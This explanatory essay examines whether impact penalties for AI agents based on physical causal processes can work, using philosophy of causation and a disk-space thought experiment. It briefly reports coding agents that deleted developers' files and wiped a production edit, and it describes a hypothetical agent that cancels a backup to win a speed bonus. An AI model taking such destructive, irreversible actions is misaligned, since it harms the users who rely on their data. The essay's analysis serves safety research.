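# The mere-connection objection to process-based impact penalties for AI agents

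## What is a process-based impact penalty, and what is the objection to it?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world beyond its task. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer has to define what counts as changing the world. One definition counts whatever would have been different had the agent acted otherwise. A process-based penalty instead counts whatever the agent's actions led to through actual physical processes, such as heat, motion and electrical signals.

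The physical definition draws on process theories of causation, which the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed from the 1980s on. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward objected that a process can connect two events even though the earlier event made no relevant difference to the later one. If they are right, a process-based penalty may punish an agent for many things that do not matter.

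### Why designers want impact penalties

A reward function leaves out part of what its designer wants. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward the designer wants into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat its surroundings. The task part is fairly easy to write down, since the designer built the agent for that task. The other part is harder because it has to cover everything that could go wrong. But people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes of any kind can serve as a rough substitute for the missing part.

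Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a related argument. Its examples are the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted brooms keep filling a cauldron that is already full, and an AI told to paint all cars pink that does so with self-replicating nanomachines. A list of bad side effects written in advance would be long, every item would depend on human values, and gaps would appear as soon as the agent learned to affect something new. The hope is that "have few side effects" is a simpler idea than "have no bad side effects", and so easier to define or teach, though the entry goes on to list many difficulties.

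Press reports from 2026 illustrate these accidents. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the coding agent Claude Code allegedly destroyed a developer's work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly looked at the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation, for instance by replacing real tools with simulated ones. Some newer systems block tool calls that would be hard to reverse. An impact penalty acts earlier than evaluation or blocking, because it is part of what the agent is trying to maximize.

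The general form is short:

$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{measured impact}$$

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the agent gives to measured impact relative to its task. At zero, the agent ignores its side effects. At a very high value, the task hardly matters and the agent picks whatever has the lowest measured impact. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove that under mild conditions their own penalty has a value of λ beyond which the agent always falls back on its designated safe action. They therefore adjust λ during use, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after good ones.

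Most of the disagreement is about how to measure impact. In nearly all published proposals the answer involves a baseline, meaning a state or course of events with which to compare the agent's effects. Lindner and colleagues write the penalty as λ · d(s, b), where s is the state the world is actually in, b is the baseline state and d is some measure of the distance between them. They say this covers most proposals in the literature. Attainable utility preservation, a well-known method, compares abilities instead of states. It takes a set of other goals the agent might have had, and for each goal i it asks how well the agent could do after the action a it is considering and how well after a baseline action a₀, often "do nothing". The penalty adds up the differences:

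$$\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|$$

Here Q is the total future reward an ideal agent could expect for that goal, with later rewards counting for less. Overman and Bayati keep the formula but replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which may be smaller AI models.

### Production and dependence

Penalties with a baseline treat an effect as a difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher Ned Hall calls this concept of causation dependence. In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), he distinguishes it from a second concept, production, and argues that both are genuine.

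An event depends on an earlier one if it would not have occurred without the earlier one. This condition is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. An event produces another if it brings the other about through a connected chain of events.

Production and dependence usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives a moment sooner and shatters it. Her throw produced the shattering, but the shattering did not depend on it, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. In Hall's example of dependence without production, Suzy is a bomber pilot and Billy is her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy fighter hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never notices, and she bombs her target as planned. The bombing depended on Billy's shot, because the enemy would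 otherwise have shot her down, but no physical connection runs from that shot to the bombing.

People are more confident about some of these cases than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), nearly everyone judges that an event which pre-empts a backup is a cause. In Hall's informal polling, opinions varied quite a lot on whether Billy's shot caused the bombing. Hall is also much surer that the distinction is real than he is of any particular analysis of production. Salmon and Dowe give the best-developed physical account of something like production.

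### Processes, interactions and conserved quantities

A conserved quantity is one whose total stays constant in a closed system, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. In Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* (2004), a causal process is the path through space and time, or "world-line", of any object that has a conserved quantity. A causal interaction is "an intersection of world-lines that involves exchange of a ...". In Dowe's example, someone throws a rock through a window. The rock has momentum, so its path is a causal process. When the rock hits the window, the two exchange momentum, so the collision is a causal interaction. The process and the interaction together link the throw to the breakage.

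Salmon defines an interaction the same way as Dowe, but his definition of a process is a little stricter. Dowe requires only that the object possess some amount of a conserved quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, Salmon requires the object to transmit a nonzero amount at each moment of its history. An object transmits a quantity when it holds a fixed amount of it all the way from one point to another, without exchanging any in between.

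Both definitions separate real processes from things that only look like them. When a ball rolls across a sunlit floor, it has energy and momentum, and it passes some of them on to any skittle it hits. Its shadow has a shape, a position and a speed, but no energy or momentum of its own, and it slides across the skittle without pushing it. Philosophers call the shadow's path a pseudo-process. A spot of light moving across a wall is another example. The spot could move faster than light if the lamp were strong enough and the wall large and distant enough, which physics allows because nothing travels with the spot. On Salmon's account, the spot does not transmit energy because it needs a new interaction at every point. Dowe says the energy belongs to the lit patches of wall. The spot is not a causal process on either account, and the choice between them makes little difference for a computer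 that warms the air around it.

### The proposal

With these definitions a designer could try to measure impact without a baseline. Call any later event or state a trace of an action if causal processes and interactions link it to that action, however faintly. A process-based penalty is then

$$\text{score}(a) = \text{task reward}(a) - \lambda \times M(\text{traces of } a)$$

where M might be a plain count of the traces or a total of some physical amount, such as the joules of energy they involve. A penalty that compares what happened with what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise is dependence-based.

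The attraction is that everything in M actually happened, and in principle an engineer with enough sensors could measure it. A counterfactual comparison involves two worlds, and only one can be observed, so someone has to imagine the other. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) call this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Did I do that?*, a paper on how a learning agent can tell which changes it controls. The designer also has to choose which other world to imagine, and the obvious choice, one where the agent does nothing, can be a bad one. An agent driving on a motorway, for example, cannot safely do nothing.

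Backups are another reason to base the penalty on what an agent produces. Arbital describes two AI systems with the same task, either of which would finish the job if the other stopped. Each can reason that the outcome would be almost the same without it and so count its own impact as close to zero, even though together they change a great deal. Suzy and Billy could each reason the same way by citing the other's rock. A penalty on what an agent produced would still apply to each system for its own share of the work.

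Salmon also wanted to do without counterfactuals. His 1984 theory identified a causal process by its ability to carry a mark, a local change in its structure, and the test for this depended on how the process would have behaved without interactions. The definitions in terms of conserved quantities don't use counterfactuals, and Salmon called his 1994 paper on the subject "Causality Without Counterfactuals". If the conserved-quantity theory succeeds, a designer can define an effect using only the actual course of events and the laws of physics.

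No published measure seems to work entirely this way. *Low impact* comes closest in wording. It considers instructing the agent to minimize the number of variables it causally affects, but rejects this because every event has some tiny effect on every later one. Relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), uses a baseline state from the start. Even measures that use the language of actual causation involve a comparison. Corcoll and colleagues take the change that followed an action and subtract the average change across all the actions the agent could have taken, though they use the result to reward exploration and do not penalize anything. In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022), an agent's blame for an outcome increases when its action brings the outcome nearer, relative to actions that would postpone it.

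Some penalties in robotics are closer to the proposal. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) trained a robot hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force, and penalized it for sudden contact along the way. They measured impact as the rise in force at a fingertip from one time step to the next, max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ). This compares two readings from the actual world, with no imagined alternative. With only the task reward and this penalty, the hand learned to avoid touching anything, because it ran into the penalty before it found the reward. Adding a reward for curiosity about the penalty solved the problem. The Farama Foundation's *Ant*, a widely used simulated robot, has a similar penalty of 0.0005 times the square of the external contact forces.

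These penalties apply to real exchanges of momentum, but only at the robot's own body. They ignore what the block does after the hand lets go. The formula used by Huang and colleagues also penalizes small impacts only lightly, following a curve that would ideally express the probability of damage, so it already reflects the designers' view of which contacts matter. Nobody appears to have built a penalty that follows every trace of an agent's actions through the world, so the process-based penalty is best read as a proposal to examine.

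### The disk-space example

An invented case helps test the proposal. An agent looks after a server with two disks. The main disk holds a project's data. The second disk is nearly full, and the agent's task is to have a set amount of space free on it by morning. Overnight, a backup job is due to copy the project's data to the second disk for the first time. The copy would fit, but it would leave less free space than the task requires. The table gives invented figures for the agent's three options.

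| Option | Task reward | Heat released | Project data after the main disk fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0 | 50 joules | safe in the backup |
| B: delete temporary files | 10 | 12,000 joules | safe in the backup |
| C: cancel the nightly backup | 10 | 200 joules | lost |

The last column refers to a week later, when the main disk fails for reasons unrelated to the agent. Under A and B the backup has run and someone can restore the data. Under C the job stays cancelled and no other copy exists. The task reward depends only on the free space in the morning, so it is the same for B and C.

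The joule figures cover only the heat the server gives off in carrying out the option itself. They exclude heat from the backup job, which runs under A and B without any action by the agent. B has by far the highest figure, about the heat a 60-watt bulb gives off in 200 seconds, because deleting a very large number of small files keeps the processor and disk busy for some minutes. Even doing nothing takes 50 joules, because the agent has to run to decide on it. Each option also adds entries to the server's log (under A, an entry that the agent took no action), and warm air from the server stirs the air in the room.

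Causal processes connect every option to a warmer room, new log entries and small currents of air, and all of these connections are real by Dowe's and Salmon's definitions. The person who asked for disk space presumably cares about none of them, but cares a great deal about whether the data survive. Hitchcock's and Woodward's point, applied here, is that the definitions do not distinguish the effects that matter from those that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Woodward's argument that knowing a process carries a conserved quantity does not settle which of its features mattered to a given outcome. His example is a chalk mark that rides on a billiard ball without helping to sink another ball. A link that is physically real but irrelevant to the outcome is a mere connection. A designer who penalizes an agent for its traces must therefore say which traces matter, and it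 is not obvious that facts about processes are enough to do so.

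## Why does a causal connection not show that a feature mattered?

The objection began as a criticism of Salmon's causal-process theory of scientific explanation. Salmon had rejected an earlier theory because it let irrelevant facts pass as explanations. Hitchcock (1995) argued in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* that Salmon's own theory has the same fault.

### Hexed salt and birth control pills

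The earlier theory was Carl Hempel's. He held that explaining an event means deducing it from a law of nature and the circumstances. For example, a gas expanded because someone heated it at constant pressure, and all gases expand when heated at constant pressure.

Some deductions fit this pattern but explain nothing. In an example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, someone casts a dissolving spell on table salt, and the salt then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the result follows from a true generalization and a true description of the circumstances, but the salt would have dissolved without the spell. In Salmon's own example, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but Jones would not have become pregnant without them either.

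In 1971 Salmon proposed to exclude such cases by requiring statistical relevance. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B, within a group A, when

$$P(B \mid A \text{ and } C) \neq P(B \mid A \text{ and not } C)$$

Let A be men, C taking the pills, and B becoming pregnant. Both probabilities are zero because men don't become pregnant whether or not they take the pills, so the pills are irrelevant to why Jones doesn't become pregnant. Among women the two probabilities differ, so the pills are relevant. The spell is irrelevant because hexed and unhexed salt dissolve equally often.

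By 1984 Salmon had decided that statistics were not enough to explain an event. One difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, is that different causal arrangements can yield the same statistics. Suppose a fall in air pressure causes both a drop in the barometer reading and a storm. The same pattern of statistical relevance could appear if the barometer changed the air pressure, which then caused the storm. Salmon concluded that relevance is a causal matter. On his new theory, we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it.

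This excludes the spell only if nothing passes from the witch to the salt. Hitchcock supposes that she touches the salt with a wand. The touch is a causal interaction, and nothing in Salmon's theory excludes it from the explanation. (Even a spell spoken aloud would send sound waves to the salt.) The pills are in much closer contact with Jones than the wand is with the salt. They dissolve inside him, their components enter his blood, and his body breaks them down. When Ms Jones takes the same pills, causal processes run through her body too, although different ones, and in her case the pills do prevent pregnancy. Since the processes are causal in both cases, the presence of causal processes can't be what distinguishes her case from his.

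### The pool shot

Digestion is hard to follow in detail, so Hitchcock invented a simpler case. A pool player, Pennsylvania Slims, rubs blue chalk on her cue stick. The cue ball, the eight ball and the corner pocket lie in a straight line. She strikes the cue ball, which picks up momentum and a blue spot from the stick and knocks the eight ball into the pocket.

The cue ball's momentum mattered to where the eight ball went, but its blue chalk spot did not. A description of the causal processes doesn't show this difference. Working backwards from the pocket, the description includes the rolling eight ball (a causal process), the collision (a causal interaction), the rolling cue ball (another process) and the strike of the stick (another interaction). Salmon's theory requires nothing more. The description leaves out both momentum and chalk because it identifies the cue ball only as a causal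 process.

A defender of Salmon could say that the relevant feature is whatever makes the cue ball's path a causal process, but this does not separate the momentum from the blue chalk spot. On Salmon's 1984 theory, a process is causal if it can carry a mark. The momentum and the spot are both marks, since the ball would not have had either without the strike and kept most of each while rolling. Either is enough to make the path causal. In the encyclopedia's version of the story, some chalk even rubs off on the eight ball, so chalk, like momentum, travels from the stick to the pocket.

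Hitchcock argues that relevance holds between properties, whereas Salmon's theory connects regions of space and time. The cue ball's momentum, for example, is relevant to whether the eight ball ends up in the pocket. But the cue ball's path is a region of space-time, and the ball carries many properties along it. A map of such paths shows where an influence could have passed, but not which of those properties affected the outcome.

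He compares Salmon to seventeenth-century mechanical philosophers such as Descartes, who hoped to explain every physical phenomenon by the size, shape, position and motion of bodies. Their theory was attractive because it assumed so little, but that also left it unable to explain the world. A process-based penalty attracts designers for a similar reason.

People's judgments of relevance in these examples match their judgments about counterfactuals. The salt would have dissolved without the spell, Jones would have avoided pregnancy without the pills, and the eight ball would have gone in without the blue spot. Hitchcock concludes only that a good account of relevance should give roughly the same answers as counterfactual dependence. He leaves open whether relevance consists in counterfactual dependence, and he grants that statistical relevance usually gives the same answers too.

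He cites Woodward as an example of a more promising approach. Woodward holds that an explanation must help answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long charged wire. Changing the wire's charge density or shape would change the field, but painting the wire another color would not, so an explanation of the field should leave out the color.

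### Does it help to use conserved quantities?

In 1994 Salmon followed Dowe in replacing marks with conserved quantities. This distinguishes momentum, which is conserved, from the chalk's blueness, which is not, but it doesn't identify which conserved quantity matters to an outcome. The new definitions require only that each process and interaction involve some conserved quantity. Hitchcock says that the rolling cue ball carries linear momentum (motion along a line), angular momentum (spin) and electric charge, but only the linear momentum matters to where the eight ball ends up. Even a complete list of the quantities the ball carried would not show which one mattered.

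And this kind of example should suit the theory best. In many others, the relevant property isn't a conserved quantity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, neither having taken birth control pills nor being pregnant appears in any conservation law. The pills have mass and charge, but that is true whichever of the Joneses swallows them.

Hitchcock also doubts that the new definitions do what they were meant to do. A shadow of constant size moving across an evenly charged metal plate always contains the same amount of charge, so the definitions seem to wrongly count it as a causal process. Salmon and Dowe answered that the charge belongs to the plate. The definitions may also be circular. They use conserved quantities to define causal interactions, but the definition of a conserved quantity mentions a closed system, which seems to be one that has no causal interactions with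 anything outside it. The argument about relevance does not depend on either objection and works even if the definitions perfectly separate causal processes from shadows.

Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) makes the general argument that the feature that makes a process causal "tells us nothing about which features" matter to the outcome, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia's article on scientific explanation says more cautiously that this feature "may tell us little". The cautious version seems better, since finding a process that carries momentum at least narrows the search, and it is enough to support the objection.

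The problem also arises in cases less odd than hexed salt. *Mechanisms revisited* (Woodward 2011) describes a smoker with yellow fingers and a cough. Smoking causes both, and neither causes the other. But sound waves from the cough strike the fingers and give them a little energy. The yellow deposit also adds a little mass to the fingers, which very slightly increases their gravitational pull on the parts of the body that do the coughing. Physical connections therefore run in both directions, yet scrubbing the fingers would do nothing for the cough. Woodward adds that the result of the pool shot depends on the details of the energy and momentum that the stick passes on, not just on whether it passes some on.

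There is some evidence that ordinary people judge connection and difference-making separately. Woodward discusses a 1992 experiment by Anne Schlottmann and David Shanks in which people watched one object move up to another, which then moved off. The experimenters varied the delay between the two movements and how much the second movement depended on the collision. In some trials, the second object was just as likely to move when nothing had hit it. When asked whether it looked as though the first object had made the second one move, people responded to the delay and ignored the dependence. When asked how necessary the collisions were, they responded mostly to the dependence. Woodward thinks people use two different ways of thinking about causation to answer the two questions, though he makes clear that this is his interpretation and not the experimenters'. A designer who wants an agent to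 leave the world roughly as it would have been is interested in dependence.

A full record of the processes also includes details that could have been different without changing the outcome. In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, an earlier critique of Salmon, Woodward objected that tracing an event's actual history leaves out whether other possible histories would have ended the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a freeze that raises the price of oranges. A complete account of the physical processes involved would record who paid in cash and who paid by card, and whether news of the freeze spread by telephone or email, but the price would have been about the same in any case. Much of what happens inside a computer also makes no difference to the result. For example, deleting a file frees the same amount of space wherever the file was on the disk.

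### Dowe's reply

In the abstract of his reply, *Causality and explanation* (1997), Salmon called Hitchcock's criticisms "fundamental" and "constructive". In a 2000 book, Dowe added a condition meant to exclude irrelevant connections. He then reached a different answer in conversation with Salmon, and published it after Salmon's death. In *Causation and Misconnections* (2004), he discusses two examples and argues that the supposedly irrelevant connections are cases of causation after all.

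In one example, someone photographs a game of billiards, and the flash goes off just as the white ball strikes the black ball, which rolls into the pocket. The flash seems irrelevant to the black ball going in, yet its light gives the ball a little energy during the collision. In the other example, John turns on a heater, Jane comes in and opens a window, and the room ends up colder than it started. Nobody would say that John's heater made the room colder, but causal processes lead from the heater to the cold room.

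For Dowe, the flash is a cause only if its light changes the momentum of the balls. Even a tiny change is enough, because on his theory "all contributions count as causes, however small". People ignore the flash for pragmatic reasons, meaning that their interests and purposes guide what they choose to mention. Dowe traces this idea to John Stuart Mill. An explosion requires both a lit match and oxygen, but people name the match as the cause because they can control it and may be held responsible for striking it. Similarly, a mother who sends her son out for milk is among the causes of his stealing chocolate at the shop, although few people would say so.

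Dowe first redescribes the effect in the heater case. "Colder than before" covers many possible temperatures, but his theory deals with definite physical quantities, so the effect has to be the room's actual temperature, say 4 °C. The heater and the open window both contributed to that temperature, which would have been lower without the heater. Dowe expects people to say no if asked whether turning on the heater caused the room to get colder, but yes if asked whether turning on the heater, together with other factors, caused the room to be at 4 °C an hour later. The physical events are the same in both questions, and he concludes that the answers differ because the questions draw attention to different things.

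He has a more general reason for discounting intuitions. His theory is about what causation is in the physical world, not how people use the word "cause". He says nobody has checked whether philosophers' intuitions match other people's, and he suspects that everyone's intuitions lean towards questions of responsibility.

As a defense of a theory of causation, this is reasonable. Hausman (2002) had already recommended much the same move in *Physical causation*, a review of Dowe's book. In his example, someone hits a tennis ball against a wall, and the wall remains standing. The ball gives the wall some momentum, so the two are causally connected, yet nobody says that hitting the ball caused the wall to stay up. Hausman thought Dowe should accept the connection and explain separately why people deny the causal claim. He thought some of the reasons come from the tie between causation and explanation,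 where Hitchcock's argument began, rather than from pragmatics. He also warned that a theory which strays too far from what people and scientists mean by causation becomes a "relatively uninteresting quasi-physics".

### Why the reply does not help a penalty

Dowe's theory includes every partial cause of an explosion, so his reply relies on an investigator who knows the purpose of the inquiry to set aside the oxygen and report the match. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, describes a similar family of views. On these views, physics gives us a vast number of causal relations, and people then select the ones that make a difference and are important for explanation, prediction or action.

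A process-based penalty involves no such person. The measure M turns the traces of an action into a number, and the agent uses that number to choose its actions. If the flash counts as a cause, the number includes its contribution. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to do so beforehand in the definition of M, which then contains a rule about what is relevant.

Dowe uses "pragmatics" to refer to human interests such as control and responsibility, and he gives no rule for applying them. To write the pragmatics into M, the designer would have to say which outcomes people care about and which features of an action bear on them. An impact penalty was supposed to make most of that work unnecessary.

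The size of a contribution is not enough to show whether it mattered. Dowe says that people ignore "negligible" contributions for pragmatic reasons, which could explain why they ignore the flash. But the heater's contribution to the final temperature may be large, and people still leave it out of their explanation of the cold because it pushed the temperature the other way.

The redescription of the effect causes more trouble. Dowe avoids the awkward result about the heater by replacing "colder than before" with an exact temperature, but a designer nearly always cares about broader outcomes. "Someone can restore the data" is true in an enormous number of physical states of the server, just as "colder than before" is true at many temperatures. Almost anything that happens nearby makes some difference to the server's exact physical state, but very few things make a difference to whether someone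 can restore the data. Hausman made a related complaint about the restriction to exact physical facts in Dowe's book. Taken strictly, the restriction implies that watering a plant never causes it to survive, because surviving covers many different physical states. This is a practical problem for the designer, since a penalty defined only over exact states cannot represent the loss of the data as such.

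### The heat and the log entry

The disk-space example contains both of Hitchcock's elements, a feature that matters and others that accompany it. In option B, the agent deletes temporary files and the server gives off 12,000 joules of heat. The warm air flows over the main disk and passes some energy to it. A week later that disk fails, say because of a worn bearing. Causal processes and interactions link the deletion to the warmed disk and the warmed disk to the failure, so the failure is by definition a trace of B. But the bearing would have given out anyway, so the link between B and the failure is a mere connection.

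Suppose the server keeps its log on the main disk. The agent's log entry is then a small physical change in the disk's surface. It moves with the disk, as the blue spot moves with the cue ball, and is still there when the disk fails. The disk's history that week includes the worn bearing, the log entry and whatever remains of the heat. All three are physically real, but only the worn bearing explains the failure.

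Dowe could reply that the heat may have slightly changed the exact moment of the failure, which would make it a partial cause of the failure at that moment. The example doesn't rule this out. But a technician reporting the incident would mention the bearing and leave out the heat, and the omission wouldn't make the report any worse. The process-based penalty would still include the link in B's total.

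Declaring heat and log entries irrelevant once and for all would not solve the problem, because relevance always concerns a particular outcome. If the server stood in a small sealed cabinet that had to stay cool, 12,000 joules might matter a good deal. Log entries can matter too. Under option C the agent cancels the backup, and an administrator who read the log entry recording this could restart the backup before the main disk failed. The entry's wording would alert the administrator, and wording is not a conserved quantity. An entry of the same length about a routine check would take about the same energy to write but would give nobody a reason to restart the backup.

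## If every trace counts equally, does the penalty still affect the agent's choice?

A designer who has no rule for separating relevant traces from irrelevant ones could count them all. In this version of the process-based penalty, M is the number of things an action touches through causal processes, and each adds the same amount to the penalty. Whether this count can guide an agent depends on how far an ordinary action's traces spread.

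### A log entry, some heat and a puff of air

In option A of the disk-space example, the agent decides to do nothing and the server logs the decision. The log entry starts as pulses of current in the processor, which are causal processes because moving electrons carry charge. When the current reaches the disk's write head, the head's magnetic field flips the magnetization of tiny patches of the surface and passes them a little energy, which is a causal interaction. The magnetized patches then move with the spinning disk, which is another causal process.

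Suppose a monitoring server collects the log every hour and keeps thirty nightly backups of it. Making each copy sends more currents through cables and write heads, and after a month there are more than thirty copies of the same line. When an administrator opens the log, light from the screen reaches their eyes. If they mention the entry to a colleague, sound waves carry the trace into another room.

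The same currents release heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives this minimum as 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and the energy modern computers use as about a billion times more. Memory chips store a bit as charge on a capacitor, and discharging the capacitor is a large part of why erasure uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum, according to *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026). *Extra cost of erasure due to quantum lifetime broadening* (2024) puts a single transistor switch at hundreds of kT, which is roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The rest of the billionfold gap presumably comes from the many switches and other parts that handle each bit.

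At Landauer's minimum, the 12,000 joules of option B could erase about 500 billion terabytes of data. A hundred-character log entry is 800 bits, and overwriting it would take about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules at the minimum and 2 × 10⁻⁹ joules at the billionfold rate. Both amounts are tiny, but either would count as much as any other trace. Better hardware could reduce this heat but not eliminate it, at least in a computer that erases its memory.

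The heat passes from the chip into a metal heat sink, then into the air the fan blows across it, then into the walls, which radiate some of it outdoors as infrared light. Energy is conserved, so the heat spreads out but never disappears, and the trace therefore has no last step.

Air carries the disturbance further. *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics* (Givental, 2026) estimates that a molecule of air at room temperature collides with others about five billion times a second and travels about 10⁻⁷ meters between collisions. Each collision is a causal interaction in Dowe's sense. A chain of collisions travels at roughly the speed of sound, so it can reach the far side of the Earth in about 16 hours. Walls slow it very little, because their atoms also pass on momentum.

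### How fast the differences grow

Reaching a molecule is one thing and noticeably changing its path is another, but in a gas the second follows the first very quickly. Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, repeats a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that treats air molecules as hard spheres. A molecule that arrives slightly off course strikes the next one at a slightly different point and leaves at a more different angle. If R is the radius of a molecule and l the distance it travels between collisions, each collision multiplies the error in direction by about l/R. After M collisions the error is

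$$\Delta\theta_M \approx \left(\frac{l}{R}\right)^M \Delta\theta_1$$

where Δθ₁ is the error at the first collision. In air, l/R is about 1,000.

Palmer imagines a butterfly on a planet in the Andromeda galaxy. When it flaps a wing, the wing's gravitational pull on a molecule in the Earth's atmosphere changes, which turns the molecule by an angle of about 10⁻⁹⁰. Each collision makes that angle about 1,000 times larger, so after about 30 collisions the molecule is moving in a completely different direction. For the pull of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe, Palmer estimates about 50 collisions, and Hammett, in a note from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, estimates about 60. At Givental's collision rate, 60 collisions take around 12 billionths of a second.

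The formula also applies to the server. Suppose that writing the log entry moves a one-gram disk arm by a centimeter. For a molecule 10,000 kilometers away, the first change of angle is about 10⁻⁴⁴, but after about 15 collisions the molecule is moving in a completely different direction than it otherwise would have. Only the difference in pull between neighboring molecules matters, since an equal pull would move them together, and allowing for this adds about five collisions. Gravity fits Dowe's definition awkwardly because the arm and the molecule never meet, but the chain of collisions through the air fits it exactly.

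Givental goes further, arguing that the path of an individual molecule has no physical meaning beyond about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Physicists generally regard lengths below 10⁻³⁵ meters as meaningless. Even with no outside disturbance, an uncertainty that small in where two molecules touch would grow to an everyday size in about 35 collisions, assuming each collision multiplies it only tenfold. If Givental is right, an engineer could not say which molecule an action sent where, even with perfect sensors, but could still easily state the total count, since it would include every molecule.

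Differences among molecules can grow into differences in the wind. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, simulated turbulent air disturbed only by thermal noise, the random jostling of its molecules. They found that swirls of size ℓ became unpredictable after a time

$$t = 3.4\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3}$$

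where ε is the rate at which a kilogram of air loses energy of motion to friction. With their value for air near the ground, this is about 2 seconds for a swirl 10 centimeters across and 17 minutes for one a kilometer across. The strength of the noise does not appear in the formula, so making the disturbance weaker would hardly delay the result. They used a simplified model because no computer can run the full equations for a flow this turbulent, and they say that the result still needs confirming for real fluids.

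Small differences take longer to change the weather. In *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, Judt (2018) ran pairs of global atmosphere simulations that differed only by random temperature changes of around 0.01 °C at the start. At first, the difference between the runs doubled in less than an hour, mostly where warm, moist air was rising. By day 5 it had spread through the whole troposphere, the layer where weather happens. It doubled about every 1.6 days between days 3 and 10, and on day 17 it reached the level expected of two unrelated states of the atmosphere. Only one pair ran long enough to reach that level, so Judt gives the limit of prediction as two to three weeks.

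Judt's starting noise was far larger than anything a server produces. All the heat from option B could warm only about 1,000 cubic meters of air by 0.01 °C, whereas Judt changed the temperature everywhere. But because small errors grow fastest, halving the starting noise would have postponed the limit by less than an hour.

The limit is in dispute. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its output matched the actual weather as closely as possible. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. This method requires knowing the later weather in advance, and the version of GraphCast they used has a coarse grid that leaves out individual storms. Whether the limit is two weeks or five hardly matters for the penalty. The server's three options eventually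 lead to rain on different days but, as Hammett points out, they don't change whether it snows in New York in July. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, compares such a change to re-rolling dice whose odds stay the same.

A count of traces doesn't depend on this growth, since a molecule counts as soon as the chain of collisions reaches it. The growth does matter to a designer who hopes to leave out very small traces, because those traces may not stay small.

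### The saturation argument

Suppose the world contains N variables, such as the position of each atom, and every option touches all of them. Writing R(a) for the task reward of option a, the score is

$$\text{score}(a) = R(a) - \lambda N$$

and the difference between any two options is

$$\text{score}(a) - \text{score}(b) = R(a) - R(b)$$

The penalty has dropped out. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the ranking as it was.

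In the disk-space example, A scores −λN, while B (deleting temporary files) and C (cancelling the backup) each score 10 − λN. B and C also tied on task reward alone, and the penalty was meant to break that tie. The agent will choose between them on some other ground. If the designer also gives a small bonus for speed, the agent will cancel the backup, because changing one setting is quicker than deleting thousands of files.

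Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't change the agent's choice, because doing nothing is penalized as much as any other option. The penalty also doesn't discourage worse actions more strongly, since steering a storm toward a city would affect no more variables than writing a log entry.

In Arbital's entry on low impact, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if an agent is told to affect as few variables as possible, the penalty is "maxed out by all actions", and the agent behaves as if there were no penalty. Even the twitch of a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually exert minute forces on atoms across the galaxy. Deciding has effects too, because transistors move electrons when they switch.

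### When the counts differ

The argument requires the count to be the same for every option, including doing nothing. Option A meets this condition because even an idle agent gives off heat and adds a log entry. If a designer instead declared that doing nothing has no traces, A would score 0, while B and C would still score 10 − λN each. The agent would then face the same fixed penalty for either action. If λN were below 10, the agent would act and be indifferent between B and C, so the backup would still be at risk. If λN were above 10, the backup would be safe, but only because the agent would never do its task.

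Stopping the count at a deadline makes less difference than one might expect. How far a trace can reach by the deadline depends on where and when it started, and B and C start on the same server at the same moment. Deleting 40,000 files gives off more heat than changing a setting, but the heat travels no faster. An agent might try to lower its count by acting later, so that the action's traces have less time to spread, but the computing it does while it waits leaves traces too.

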